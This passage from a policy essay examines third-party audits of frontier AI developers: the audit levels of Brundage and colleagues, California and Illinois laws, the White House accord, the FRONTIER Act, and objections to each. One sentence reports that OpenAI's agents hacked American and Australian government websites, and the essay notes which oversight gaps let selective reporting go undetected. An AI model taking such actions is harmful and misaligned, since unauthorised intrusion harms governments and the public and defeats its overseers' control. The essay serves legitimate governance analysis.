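| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the computer hardware, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Only the first level was in use when the plan came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought the second would be ready by the middle of the year, and that the third and fourth might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

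An auditor at the first level accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Such an audit might not expose a company that ran ten tests and published one passing result, because auditors detect selective reporting only at the second level, where they repeat some of the company's tests and read its logs. So a developer's statement that it has "passed an independent audit" is not very informative unless it also gives the level.

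The plan also does not require the money for audits to come from someone other than the company until the third level. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is too late, because auditors there misreported simple measurements when the plant paid them, and first-level AI audits leave more to the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable one.

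Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became normal. That interest is a reason to scrutinise their claim that audits are urgently needed. It matters less for their list of what each level would miss, since auditors looking for customers have little reason to advertise the limits of audits. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had argued on opposite sides about how much evidence AI rules need, both contributed to the paper.

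### The rules in December 2026

No American federal law requires an AI developer to have an outside audit. The main measures are promises, state laws and bills.

| Measure | Voluntary or binding | Outside checks on developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Each company to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | The government tests models, but nobody has to publish the results |
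| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No audit required |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors, but developers need not hire one | Standards for who may audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding, in stages from January 2027 | Yearly audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
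| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Assessors licensed by the government |

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the White House announced dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

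A careless company could meet the first deadline as easily as a careful one, so hiring an auditor will be almost no evidence about a company's safety. Knowing what the auditor may see and who may read the findings would be more informative. The federal government's tests have a similar weakness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the standards it applies, and that companies do not have to say whether they took part.

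National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to publish a required document, or fails to report an incident. The law covers large developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. That may be enough to make lawyers read a safety report carefully before it is published, but it is small compared with what a company could earn by launching a model a month early.

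The law's protection for employees may therefore matter more. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. Only the state's attorney general can sue over the other violations. Even an employee with doubtful judgement can often tell an investigator which document or test result to ask for.

California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the rules on independence. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Developers do not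 have to hire an auditor, but if somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits, and may also lead them to look for lenient ones.

Illinois went further in July by requiring yearly audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027, and the audits and whistleblower protections start a year later. Illinois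 requires more public disclosure than Gujarat did, but it has kept the arrangement that failed there, in which the company hires its own auditor.

Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for independent evaluators to test their most capable models, with an exception for companies that have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Brundage and colleagues compared the code with the laws in California and New York and found that the code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, while the state laws cover them only in part.

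Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. The original bill would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. Members of both parties support rules of this kind, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

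### Objections and replies

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the companies will meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own criteria and choose who would grade them, not asking for more oversight from his old agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, which has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His criticism is more believable because it could annoy those companies.

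OpenAI responds that it needs outside auditors because the government might not regulate. A check by an auditor the company chose is usually better than none, and evaluators do sometimes publish bad news about companies they have worked with. In September, for example, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. But the lack of a regulator does not justify letting each company choose its own auditor, since the six companies could already pay into one fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

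TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois's compulsory audits would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Judging whether a frontier model is safe is subjective, but the objection poorly describes a large part of an auditor's work, which would be checking whether a company followed its own procedure before a launch. The cost is also modest for the developers covered, which all have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit and $1 million or more for a second-level one. A $1 million audit would take less than 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

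A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting new firms and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. One advantage of a shortage is that an auditor with plenty of customers can afford to lose one. But if every developer relies on the same three or four groups, their audits will not be independent of one another, just as METR's three reviews were not.

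Developers also worry that auditors could leak a model or have it stolen. A stolen model would run without the company's safeguards, so a theft could harm the public as well as the company. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, using computers the company has secured, or letting only a few of their staff see the most sensitive material. Some systems also let an auditor test a model without seeing its internals, and without the company seeing the test questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. For now, the deepest audits would require companies to trust auditors with some of their most valuable secrets.

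Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which a developer can usually end. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Both sides have an interest in their version, and the messages that could settle the matter are not public.

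Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say too little. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A law that protects reports to a state official might not cover a conversation with an evaluator. The evaluator also cannot ask about a test that nobody has mentioned. A contract could deal with much of this by listing the records an auditor may demand and allowing any employee to answer the auditor's questions. It could also bar the company from ending the audit because it dislikes the findings.
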